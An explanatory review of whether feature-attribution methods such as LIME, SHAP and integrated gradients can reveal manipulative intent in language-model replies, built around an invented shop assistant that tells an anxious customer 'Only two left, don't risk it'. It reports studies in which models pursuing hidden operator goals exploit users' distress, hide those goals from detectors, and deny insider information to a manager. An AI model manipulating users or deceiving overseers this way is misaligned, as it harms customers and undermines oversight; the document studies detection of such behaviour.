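# Can feature attribution reveal persuasive or manipulative intent in language model outputs?

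## Persuasion, manipulation and the tools that explain model outputs

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. The best known are LIME, SHAP and saliency maps. Researchers have used them mostly on classifiers, which sort inputs such as emails or images into a few categories. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, instead write text, some of which is persuasive. It is an open question whether attribution can show that a model aimed to persuade or manipulate its reader, or only which words in the prompt led to the persuasive wording.

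Suppose an online shop that sells hiking boots has a chat assistant on its website. The shop's hidden instructions to the assistant include getting the customer to buy the $240 pair today. A customer writes that she feels anxious about spending so much and asks whether she could wait a week. The assistant answers, "Only two left, don't risk it."

The shop is invented, but models have behaved similarly in tests. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, recorded which of two options each of 15 language models recommended with no goal, then made the other option the objective in the model's hidden instructions. With no goal, one airline assistant recommended a $420 refund in all 20 trial runs. Once given the goal, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take a $150 voucher. Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's option, and 12 used the customer's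 distress or money worries to do it. The remaining model, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed it in at most about 2% of replies. Among the nine open-source models, adding the goal increased how often they used distress or money worries this way by 6.7 percentage points more for customers who said they were anxious than for those who said they were calm. The conversations were synthetic and had only one model reply each, so the results show what models write but not how customers respond.

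*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue where a random fifth of the titles were designated as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored titles placed near the top, 22.4% picked one. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that only listed sponsored titles first, and 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to persuade. Only 22.3% of that last group reported noticing any steering.

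Almost nobody has applied LIME or SHAP to model outputs to find out whether the model meant to persuade. Even explaining why an assistant recommends one product over another has had little attention, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The case for or against attribution therefore rests on theory and on experiments with related behaviours, such as flattery, lying and pursuing hidden agendas.

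### What "why did it say that?" can mean

A shop owner who finds the boot reply in the logs and asks why the assistant wrote it could want any of three things.

When the owner of a sales assistant asks why it answered a hesitant customer with a line about scarcity, the owner could be asking about the trigger, the training history, or the aim, if there was one. The trigger is whatever in the prompt brought the line about. If the line disappears when someone deletes the customer's word "anxious", or the sales target, the deleted text was part of the trigger. The training history is where the assistant picked up the habit of answering hesitation with scarcity. As for the aim, an outcome is intended, roughly, if it is part of the reason the system chose this output over another, so the owner would be asking whether the assistant produced the line because it would get the customer to buy.

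Three shops' assistants could each tell a customer that only two items are left, for different reasons. The first repeats the figure because the shop's stock list put it in the prompt. The second was trained on old chat logs in which salespeople mention low stock whenever a customer wavers, and it has learned to do the same. The third estimates how well this customer will respond to the line and favours it because the estimate is high. The customer's hesitation triggers the reply in both the second and third assistants, so a map of influential prompt words could look identical for the two, even though only the third has anything resembling an aim.

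The shop's intention is easy to confuse with the model's. The shop wrote the sales target and wanted the sale, but that does not establish whether anything inside the assistant selected words for their effect on the customer. The field's vocabulary can add to this confusion. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, use "hidden intentions" for covert, goal-directed patterns in a model's outputs, including patterns that no one planned. A researcher can find a hidden intention in that sense without establishing what happened inside the model.

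Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that a careful reader of a chat, without special tools, can only partly tell whether an assistant's push came from an operator's goal. They trained text classifiers to distinguish such pushes from spontaneous ones and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (50% is guessing). The classifiers reached about 95% when the hidden instructions stated the goal plainly. When the instructions also told the assistant to conceal the goal, the score fell to 61% on open-source models and 53% on closed ones. Training on a mixture that included concealed goals raised the closed-model score to 84%, so some traces remain, but an auditor has to know what kind of concealment to train for. Detecting that a reply exploited the customer's situation was much more robust, at 89–90% even with the goal concealed,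 so a reader can often see that a reply exploits someone's worry without knowing where the push came from.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and sycophancy

*Persuasion* is the broadest of the four terms. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, applies the term to any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Much of it is benign. For example, "These are warmer than the pair you looked at, and you said you'd be camping in January" gives the boot customer a reason she can check and reject.

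A persuasive framing is a choice of wording, emphasis or omission that moves a reader toward a belief or action, honestly or not. Omission deserves more attention than it usually gets. In the e-book experiment, praise for sponsored titles was nearly universal, but the best predictors of a sponsored choice were the caveats and perfunctory descriptions the chatbots gave rival books. The models chose their own tactics, so these are associations, not measured effects. Omission is a problem for explanation methods because it is harder to investigate the cause of a sentence the model did not write.

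*Manipulation* is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. "Don't risk it", said to someone who has just said she is anxious, is a fair example. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) includes, in its list of everyday manipulative tactics, focusing a person's attention on something she fears and heightening that fear. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition. Some treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, others as trickery, and others as pressure. Nagging and guilt trips are counterexamples to the popular idea that manipulation must be hidden, because the victim can hardly fail to notice them.

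Whether the boot shop example counts as manipulation depends on the definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. Under that definition, the example is manipulative mainly because the sales target is concealed, and even the accurate remark about warmth might count as manipulation if it served that target. Akbulut and colleagues instead ask whether the influence circumvents or degrades the person's capacity to reason. They also expect rational persuasion to have transparent goals, so an honest comparison made to serve a secret target falls somewhere between rational persuasion and manipulation.

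Definitions also differ on intent. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) found some accounts that require an intention to manipulate, one that requires only an aim together with recklessness about the means, and one that avoids the question of intent. They pointed out that a definition without intent would include accidents, such as a system that stumbles on a harmful tactic while trying actions at random. A definition with intent needs a way to measure it, and there was no consensus on one. If manipulation does not require intent, an auditor could judge the boot reply manipulative from its wording and circumstances alone, and it would matter little if an attribution tool failed to reveal an aim.

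*Deception* is causing a false belief, and it is strategic when the false belief serves a goal. "Only two left" is deceptive if the warehouse holds two hundred pairs, and the deception is strategic if the assistant gave the false number to close the sale. A true statement can also deceive. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling her, truthfully, about recent crashes. "Only two left" could be true and still deceive by leaving out tomorrow's delivery.

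Researchers classify these cases differently. Akbulut and colleagues count deception as a special case of manipulation, whereas the grading rules in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) separate the two, treating artificial urgency as manipulation and specific false claims as deception. Under those rules, the two halves of the boot reply could fall into different categories. *DECEPTICON* (2025) lists "Only X left in stock" among dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people, and notes that such messages are sometimes inaccurate. Analyzing the wording of the boot reply cannot show whether its stock claim is accurate, because that depends on what is in the warehouse.

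*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering a user or an authority at the cost of accuracy. For example, an assistant is sycophantic if it agrees with the customer that untreated leather is waterproof. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreement from praise with a simpler example, in which a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and a model may agree, compliment the user, or do both. Sycophancy is a convenient stand-in for persuasion because it is easy to measure when the right answer is known. It is an imperfect stand-in because a sycophantic reply affirms what the user already believes, while the boot reply pushes the customer toward something she was hesitating over.

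### How a language model produces a reply

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software usually draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. After "Only two left," the plausible next tokens might include "don't", "but" and "so". The boot reply came from a series of these draws, so the same prompt can yield a calmer answer on another run.

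Jiang and colleagues tested nine open-source models with no goal in the instructions, and 13.9% of replies still pushed the option that would later become the goal. Stating the goal openly raised that to 54.1%. One pushy reply is therefore weak evidence that a sales target caused it. The difference in how often models push the option with and without the target is much better evidence.

The model's input has at least two parts. The operator, here the shop, supplies the *system prompt*, and the customer supplies the *user prompt* and normally cannot see the system prompt. Shopping assistants often add material from a product catalogue too, which is one possible source of an accurate "two left".

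To turn the incoming text into next-token probabilities, the model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token, called *activations*. If an aim is more than the prompt and the fixed results of training, the activations are the only place it could exist while the model is writing. But they also carry grammar, topic, tone and everything else the model needs to continue the text.

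In *pretraining*, developers adjust a language model's parameters so that it predicts the next token across a large collection of text, which will include advertisements, sales scripts and novels with manipulative characters. In *fine-tuning*, they train it further on chosen examples or on ratings of its answers. Carroll and colleagues identify both stages as possible sources of manipulation, because a model can imitate manipulative writing and can also learn whatever behavior wins its raters' approval.

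A commercial sales agent shows how the second route might work. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes training the agent on 190,000 pairs of seller messages. In each pair, the preferred message came before progress toward a sale and the other came before a stall or an exit. This rule would favour pressure wherever pressure worked, although it does not mention pressure. The company also added 34,000 examples of constraints, along with instructions and filters against tactics such as false scarcity. Its audit then found banned pressure tactics in 0.01% of the agent's messages, but Tannenbaum runs the company that sells the agent, so the figure needs independent confirmation. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) gives a less reassuring example from models trained to win over audiences. After training, a sales pitch included an invented claim that the product's case was silicone, whereas the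 pitch before training made no claim about the material.

### Which tool addresses which "why"

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanation methods by whether they attribute a model's behavior to the input, the training data or the model's internal parts. These categories correspond fairly well to trigger, history and aim, though the match between internal parts and aim is the loosest.

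*Input attribution* estimates which parts of the input triggered the output. SHAP masks or removes tokens to see how the output changes (*When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, 2026), and averages each token's effect over many combinations of the others. LIME also hides parts of the input, then fits a simple linear model to the results. Saliency methods measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token. For the boot reply, any of these methods might give high scores to "anxious" and to the sales target. But someone must first decide what to score, because a reply is a sequence and not a single label, a difficulty that *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also notes.

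*Training-data attribution* traces an output back to the training examples that influenced it. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but this takes far too much computation for a large model with many examples. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. In the boot shop example, they might identify a batch of old sales chats.

*Probes* are small classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's activations. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on roughly 100 conversations per category to recognise whether persuasion had succeeded and whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. Because probes use the model's internal activations, they seem better suited than input attribution to detecting intent. In this study, however, the activations came from a model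 that was reading conversations between other speakers. The probes therefore detected information about someone else's persuasion, which a model could hold without intending to persuade.

*Internal features* are directions in activation space that researchers find without labels, commonly with a sparse autoencoder. Each tends to activate on one recognisable concept. Suppose a feature for sales pressure is active while the assistant writes "don't risk it". That activity alone shows only what the wording is about. To test whether the feature affects the model's behaviour, researchers can use *steering*, which means adding the direction to the activations, or subtracting it, and checking whether the behaviour changes. If subtracting it made the reply calmer, the feature would have helped cause the wording. It would still be unclear whether the feature responded to the prospect of a sale or to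 the language of selling.

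## What would show that a persuasive framing was intended

To find out whether a model wrote a pushy reply in order to make a sale, we need a definition of intent that experiments can test. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers one. An agent that takes an action intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

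In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended the payout, because he would no longer want the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He would want the fire just as much if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying it was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen. Lawyers call his intent to get the payout direct intent. A broader legal notion, indirect intent, also covers side effects that are almost certain.

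### Would the assistant still prefer the scarcity line?

Suppose the boot shop's assistant cares only about sales. Of every 100 hesitant customers, 60 would buy after "Only two left, don't risk it", and 40 of those 60 would also buy after "Of course, take a week." The assistant prefers the scarcity line, by 60 sales to 40. Now suppose instead that all 60 would also buy after the calm reply. Both replies then produce 60 sales, and the assistant has no reason to prefer the scarcity line. Because its preference depended on the extra sales, it intended the sale when it used that line.

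In Ward and colleagues' test, the expected utility of the chosen action must be no greater than that of the alternative, with the outcome fixed at what the chosen action would have produced. Here both utilities are 60, so the inequality holds. Their full definition also requires the smallest set of circumstances in which fixing the outcome is enough to satisfy the inequality. In the boot shop, that set is the 20 customers who would buy only under pressure. The assistant did not intentionally cause the other 40 sales, because those customers would have bought either way.

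Agents often have several reasons for one action. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no single benefit would be enough to make her give. Giving also puts her on the charity's newsletter list. The refined definition counts an outcome as intended if it belongs to a smallest set of outcomes that, guaranteed together, would make the alternative just as good. By this definition, Alice intends all three benefits but not the newsletter. If the boot assistant favours the scarcity line both because it sells and because training rewarded short, confident answers, guaranteeing the sale might not change the reply. An auditor who tested only the sale could wrongly conclude that it was not one of the assistant's reasons.

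The definition also covers means. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were going to turn up anyway. This is probably the most useful part of the definition for persuasion, since wanting a sale is not in itself manipulative and honest salespeople want one too. Manipulation depends more on whether the assistant intended the customer's fear, or her false belief about the stock, as a way of getting the sale. Her worry was an intended means if a calm reply would work just as well provided she felt equally worried, but a side effect if she would buy because the stock figure was useful news.

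### Trying the test on a language model

This definition of intention depends on what the agent believes and values, which is hard to determine for a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, which tests whether the agent changes what it does when the outcome is fixed. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that makes the best choice under every such intervention and departs from its alternative only when doing so is strictly better. They argue that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, is close enough to such an agent for the test to be useful, but concede that it is unclear how closely language models fit this description.

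In one of a handful of trials, a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This change is evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. In another trial, the system prompt gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting once the user mentioned a banana, but not when the user mentioned an apple.

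The test worked less well in a third case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence, which was supposed to change only the outcome, may also have alerted the model to what the text was or led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness.

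For the boot assistant, an auditor could leave the customer's message unchanged and add a note to the hidden instructions that her employer has already bought her the $240 pair and nothing she decides will change that. As a control, the auditor could instead add a note that her employer has already signed her up for the newsletter. An assistant that picks the scarcity line for its effect on sales should drop it under the first note only, while one that repeats the stock list should keep it under both.

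The test is harder to interpret for an assistant that has merely learned to answer hesitation with scarcity. It might keep the scarcity line after the sale is settled, since the customer still sounds hesitant. But if its training logs showed salespeople easing off after payment, it might have learned to drop the line without any deliberation. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a very broad range of systems can count as having intent under the behavioural definition, because it requires only a change in behaviour. The test would be more convincing if the auditor settled the sale in several unusual ways that old sales chats are unlikely to contain.

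### Why scoring the prompt answers a different question

Input attribution measures how the reply depends on words in the prompt, while Ward and colleagues test how it depends on the outcome it would bring about. Attribution can miss this second dependence entirely, because the outcome may not appear in the prompt. A model that learned to favour messages that advance a sale, as Tannenbaum's agent did, could push for one without any sales target in its instructions. Attribution would then divide the credit among the words that are in the prompt, such as "anxious" and "wait a week", and assign none to the sale.

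A high score for a sales target that does appear in the prompt is also ambiguous. The target might lead the model to choose words that will sell, or it might only make sales language more probable by association. Jiang and colleagues' comparison of replies with and without a goal leaves the same ambiguity.

The intent test is harder to distinguish from feature attribution in practice than in theory, because the only simple way to tell a language model that an outcome is settled is to write it into the prompt, which also edits the text. But the auditor's edit adds a fact about consequences, whereas attribution methods score only words that are already present, even when they average over many combinations of those words, as Shapley calculations do.

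### Four ways to see an aim that is not there

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the system trades and then denies it, which looks like a cover-up even though nothing in the system chose the denial for its effect. The paper uses this example to introduce four mistakes that researchers make when they infer deception from outputs. Its experiments used two models with public weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, so that Shkolnikov could read the probability of each possible answer before sampling one.

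*Deferred commitment* is the mistake of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice or reason. Shkolnikov showed the models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Up to that point, every run had the same transcript and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain its own secret choice. When asked later, the models still named an option, and their answers ranged over all ten. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models put about 99.9% of their answer probability on it, which shows that they can keep a secret choice when one exists.

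The models' explanations are more relevant to persuasion. After sampling had picked an option and added it to the transcript, the models gave reasons for their "choice" that fitted that option. Similarly, a shop owner who asks the boot assistant why it mentioned low stock may get a fitting reason that the assistant composed afterwards.

*Selection misattribution* is the mistake of assuming that the model preferred whatever it happened to output. Shkolnikov gave the models an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. Under the usual sampling rules, the false answer was possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false, including some where the model had given the true answer a higher probability. When Shkolnikov then used a random selector to choose the answer, it returned the false one about 53% of the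 time. Looking at the probabilities, or at many samples, avoids this mistake.

A model can also prefer a false answer for some reason other than that it misleads. Mistaking such a preference for an intent to mislead is *utility misattribution*. To tell the two apart, Shkolnikov adapted an insider-trading scenario that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published in 2023. A trading system called Alpha receives a secret merger tip and buys the stock. A manager called Amy later asks whether Alpha had non-public information before the trade. In one version, Amy already knows about the tip, so a denial cannot fool her. In the other, she knows only what Alpha reports.

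When no money depended on the answer, Amy's ignorance raised the preference for concealment by 33 percentage points in Gemma and by 13 in Qwen. The idea is similar to Ward and colleagues' test, which guarantees the outcome whatever the agent does, while Shkolnikov makes it unattainable. In both cases, the agent's answer can't change the outcome. The equivalent in the boot shop would be to tell the assistant that the customer can see the live stock count on her screen.

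The result is some of the more direct evidence that a model's wording can depend on what its reader knows, but it is fragile. When "yes" was the honest answer, the effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, but it fell to 8 and 1 when Shkolnikov reversed the question so that "no" was honest. A follow-up could not establish that the expected change in Amy's beliefs caused the effect.

Shkolnikov also tested whether the models concealed the tip for profit. If they did, telling Alpha to maximise returns should make it conceal more when concealment protects the gains and less when concealment forfeits them. With positively framed questions, the instruction instead raised concealment in both situations, by 12 and 3 points for Gemma and by 9 and 4 for Qwen. But the models failed checks on whether they understood the payoff rules, so this part of the experiment cannot show whether profit mattered.

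The last mistake, *emergence misattribution*, is to conclude that a model invented a deceptive strategy when the prompt or the training data supplied it. Shkolnikov compared prompts that gave Alpha an objective and a reason to hide the tip with prompts that also spelled out the tactic of crediting public analysis. Spelling out the tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. This shows that an objective without explicit instructions produces less concealment, but not that the models couldn't have worked out the tactic themselves. If they had used the tactic without being told it, that wouldn't prove they invented it either, because they could have learned it in pretraining.

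### Does an aim from the system prompt count?

One could object that the aim belongs to the shop if the boot assistant pushes a sale because the shop told it to. Ward and colleagues do not require an aim to originate in the model. GPT-4 got the banana goal from its prompt, and they still conclude that it intended to make the user say the word. Shkolnikov agrees that a system can deceive in pursuit of an objective someone else gave it, but reserves the word *agency* for behaviour driven by the system's own objective, and argues that no experiment on deception has yet demonstrated agency in this sense.

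Shkolnikov tried to separate the two by telling the models that Alpha's profits were fictional and that they would receive their own score. The score had more influence than Alpha's profits, at about 6 points versus 1 for Gemma and 11 versus 3 for Qwen. The comparison was exploratory, and because the prompt also supplied the score, it could not reveal an aim that came from the model rather than the prompt.

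Requiring a goal to originate with the model seems too strict a test of whether a framing was intended. Everything a language model does comes from its training, its input and chance. Salespeople get their targets from an employer and still mean to sell. It is more useful to distinguish between being given a target and being given a script. If the shop's instructions are "get her to buy today", the assistant has to find words that might achieve this, and it can choose them partly because they might lead to a sale. If the instructions are "mention low stock whenever a customer hesitates", the assistant can comply without regard to whether she buys. Shkolnikov makes a similar point about a person who reads out a misleading script.

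Where the aim came from still matters for deciding who is to blame and how to fix it. A shop can delete a sales target from its instructions in a minute, but whoever trains the model would have to remove a habit it learned in training.

### Manipulation without an intention to manipulate

It may not be necessary to show intent. On the *indifference view*, developed by the philosopher Michael Klenk, influence is manipulative if it pursues a goal and the influencer did not choose the means in order to reveal reasons to the other person. The manipulator only has to be indifferent to whether the influence gives the person a good reason, and need not want to deceive anyone or exploit a weakness. *Beyond Technical Transparency* (Petrocchi, Tiribelli et al., 2025) applies this view to language models. On its account, even a correct and helpful answer can be manipulative if the model gives no reasons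 for its influence.

The indifference view makes the auditor's job easier, but it excludes accidental influence, so the auditor must still show that the scarcity line served some goal. The auditor must also show something about how the assistant chose the line. One way to do this would be to change the stock count in the assistant's prompt from two to two hundred. If the assistant still wrote "Only two left", its choice evidently did not depend on the fact that would have made the line a good reason to hurry. Input attribution might help here, because the stock count, unlike the sale, is in the prompt.

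Petrocchi and colleagues propose that models disclose the influence themselves through *explanatory metadata*, which are informative, justificatory, causal or precautionary notes attached to each answer. A note might explain which points in the question shaped the answer, how confident the model is, or what constraint it is working under. They outline software that would turn saliency maps, confidence scores, active rules, alternative answers and the user's profile into readable text. They describe how they would test the idea but report no results.

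But an explanation can itself be inaccurate or persuasive. Petrocchi and colleagues concede that the system exerting the influence also generates the explanations, and they warn that designers can use a show of transparency to steer people. Shkolnikov's guessing game gives some support to the concern about inaccuracy, since the models readily explained choices they had not made at the time they claimed.

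A note such as "I mentioned stock because you were undecided" might accurately describe the trigger but omit the sales target. In one of Petrocchi and colleagues' examples, a tutoring chatbot explains, without revealing its configuration, why it will not give a homework answer. That is harmless in a tutor, but a shop could hide its sales target in the same way. To evaluate the explanations, the researchers plan to ask users how much they trust them, but a persuasive explanation would score well whether or not it was accurate. They also plan to compare the quality of users' decisions, which is a better test.

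Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques with "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" a person's behaviour. The technique must also appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* confirms that, because of the words "or the effect", the prohibition does not require intent. Where there is an objective, it may belong to the provider, to the business using the system or to the system itself, which may have learned manipulative techniques from its training data without anyone intending it.

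Purpose still matters somewhat. The Commission excludes manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the company took suitable precautions against any reasonably likely significant harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Article 5 to address sexual images and child abuse material, not manipulation. The boot shop is probably at little risk under the article, since $240 is unlikely to amount to significant harm. *Recital 29* of the Act also states that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

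An auditor who does want to establish intent, for a regulator or for any other reason, needs evidence on these points:

- The model favoured the persuasive wording before sampling, and did so across repeated runs and rephrased prompts.
- The preference weakens when the reply can no longer affect the outcome. It does not weaken in the same way when the auditor settles some irrelevant outcome.
- If the charge is manipulation or deception, the model intended the means, such as the reader's fear or false belief, and not only the sale.
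- The reason was already at work when the model wrote the reply. An explanation that the model gives afterwards is not enough, though an internal sign of the intended reply might be, if changing it changes the wording.
- If the charge is that the aim was the model's own, the aim did not come from the prompt. This needs separate evidence, and a framing can be intended without it.

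## How input attribution works on generated text, and what it can prove

LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients score each part of the input by how much it contributed to a single number, such as the probability that an email is spam. The boot reply is a sentence, so an auditor has to choose a number to represent it, and the scores depend heavily on that choice.

### How the three methods divide the credit

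LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near the input in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method for classifiers. To explain a prediction about a text, the software deletes random words to make a large number of altered copies, and records the model's output f(z) for each copy z. It then looks for the linear model g that minimises

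Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

Here z′ is a list of ones and zeros marking which words the copy kept. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) limits how many words the explanation can use. The linear model's coefficients, one per word, are the scores.

In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. LIME is well suited to finding triggers like this, but the linear model it fits cannot represent two words that matter only in combination. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear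 even close to the example, and they suggest reporting how well the linear model fits.

Their version of LIME uses a linear model to predict a probability, which has to lie between 0 and 1, although a linear model can produce any number. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the option of predicting logits, the unbounded scores a classifier computes before converting them to probabilities. Logits suit a linear model better, but the coefficients then describe changes in logits, which are harder to relate to the classifier's final decision.

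SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, imagine adding the parts of an input one at a time and noting how much the output changes when each part arrives. A part's effect can depend on what is already there, so they average over every possible order. For an input with M parts, the score of part i is

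φᵢ = Σ [ |A|! (M − |A| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(A and i) − v(A) ]

The sum runs over every group A of parts other than i. |A| is the number of parts in the group, and v(A) is the model's expected output given only those parts. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in A come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up scores, only Shapley values have three properties. First, the scores and the starting value sum to the model's output. Second, a part that is absent scores zero. Third, if a change to the model makes a part contribute at least as much as before, whatever else is in the input, its score does not fall. They also found that LIME's regression yields Shapley values when the copies have particular weights, and they called this method Kernel SHAP. The number of groups doubles with every extra part, so for long inputs the software can only estimate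 the scores.

Integrated gradients is a saliency method, so it works from the model's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as the input changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed that the gradient at the actual input can miss a decisive feature. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At a value of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the feature is responsible for the entire rise. Their method avoids this by starting from a blank baseline x′, moving in a straight line to the real input x, and adding up the gradients along the way:

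IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In a language model, the inputs are embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens), and the baseline is usually all zeros. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. This property is called *completeness*, and SHAP has it too.

Complete methods can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where the inputs are 1 and 3 and both baselines are 0. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the input with the value 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties.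 *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supplied four sets of properties that each single it out. These results establish how the credit adds up, but they don't show whether it is useful for a particular purpose.

Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks with the same outputs for every input receive the same scores, however different they are inside. This is sensible if the aim is to explain a prediction in terms of the input. But if two sales assistants always produced the same outputs, their scores would be identical even if only one of them represented the customer's likely purchase internally. LIME and SHAP have the same limitation when they treat the model as a black box, because they use only its outputs.

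### Choosing the parts of the prompt and the number to explain

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adapts LIME and SHAP to models that summarise a text or answer questions about it. Its framework, MExGen, scores each sentence of the text, then splits only the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words and scores those. This takes far fewer runs of the model than scoring every word, and phrases are easier to interpret than fragments of words.

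By default, MExGen does not score the system prompt, because Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider system prompts usually irrelevant to attribution. That is reasonable for a summary of a news article. In the boot shop example, it would leave out the sales target in the system prompt, and MExGen would probably attribute much of the pushy reply to the customer's own words.

The framework's simplified version of LIME deletes only two or three parts at a time and needs about five to ten runs per part, whereas standard LIME uses thousands of runs in total. Its simplified version of SHAP considers deletions only among parts within one or two positions of each other. If the shop's sales target and the customer's worry were many sentences apart, this version would never delete both at once, so it could not distinguish two separate effects from one effect that needs both.

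As for the number to explain, Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend the average log-probability of the original reply when the model makes its token probabilities available:

(1/ℓ) × Σ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where ℓ is the number of tokens in the reply and yₜ is the token at position t. The software deletes part of the prompt and calculates how much less likely the same reply becomes. If the model returns only text, the software instead generates a new reply to the shortened prompt and measures its similarity to the original. The two approaches gave noticeably different rankings. In two of the tests, the rank correlation between log-probability scores and the various similarity-based scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Similarity seems especially risky for studying persuasion, since "Only two left, but take your time" shares half its words with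 the boot reply and applies much less pressure.

To check the scores, the researchers deleted the highest-scoring parts and measured how much the output changed. MExGen's versions of LIME and SHAP picked more influential parts than an existing SHAP tool in seven of eight model-dataset combinations. They also did better than the models' own rankings of what had influenced them. A survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners is a reason not to judge such explanations by eye. In it, 57% thought that scores based on one similarity measure explained the model better, against 35% for scores based on log-probability, although the log-probability scores had performed well across the automated tests.

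There are also different ways to remove a word. MExGen deletes it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the word's place in the prompt and averages over everything that could have stood there, giving more weight to words the model rates as more probable. It then divides the probability of the reply given the full prompt by its probability with that word unknown, and takes the logarithm as the score. Suppose the customer writes, "I feel anxious about spending so much." Deleting "anxious" leaves a broken sentence. Averaging compares "anxious" with words such as "nervous" and "guilty", which might lead to the same scarcity line, so "anxious" could score close to zero even if the assistant responds strongly to worried customers. Deleting or rewriting the whole expression of worry would be a better test of that response.

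### The reply's own words are part of the input

Once the boot assistant has written "Only two left, don't", those words become part of the input and help to predict the next word, "risk", so an attribution method will give them credit for it. This correctly explains the next word, but not how the prompt led to the reply.

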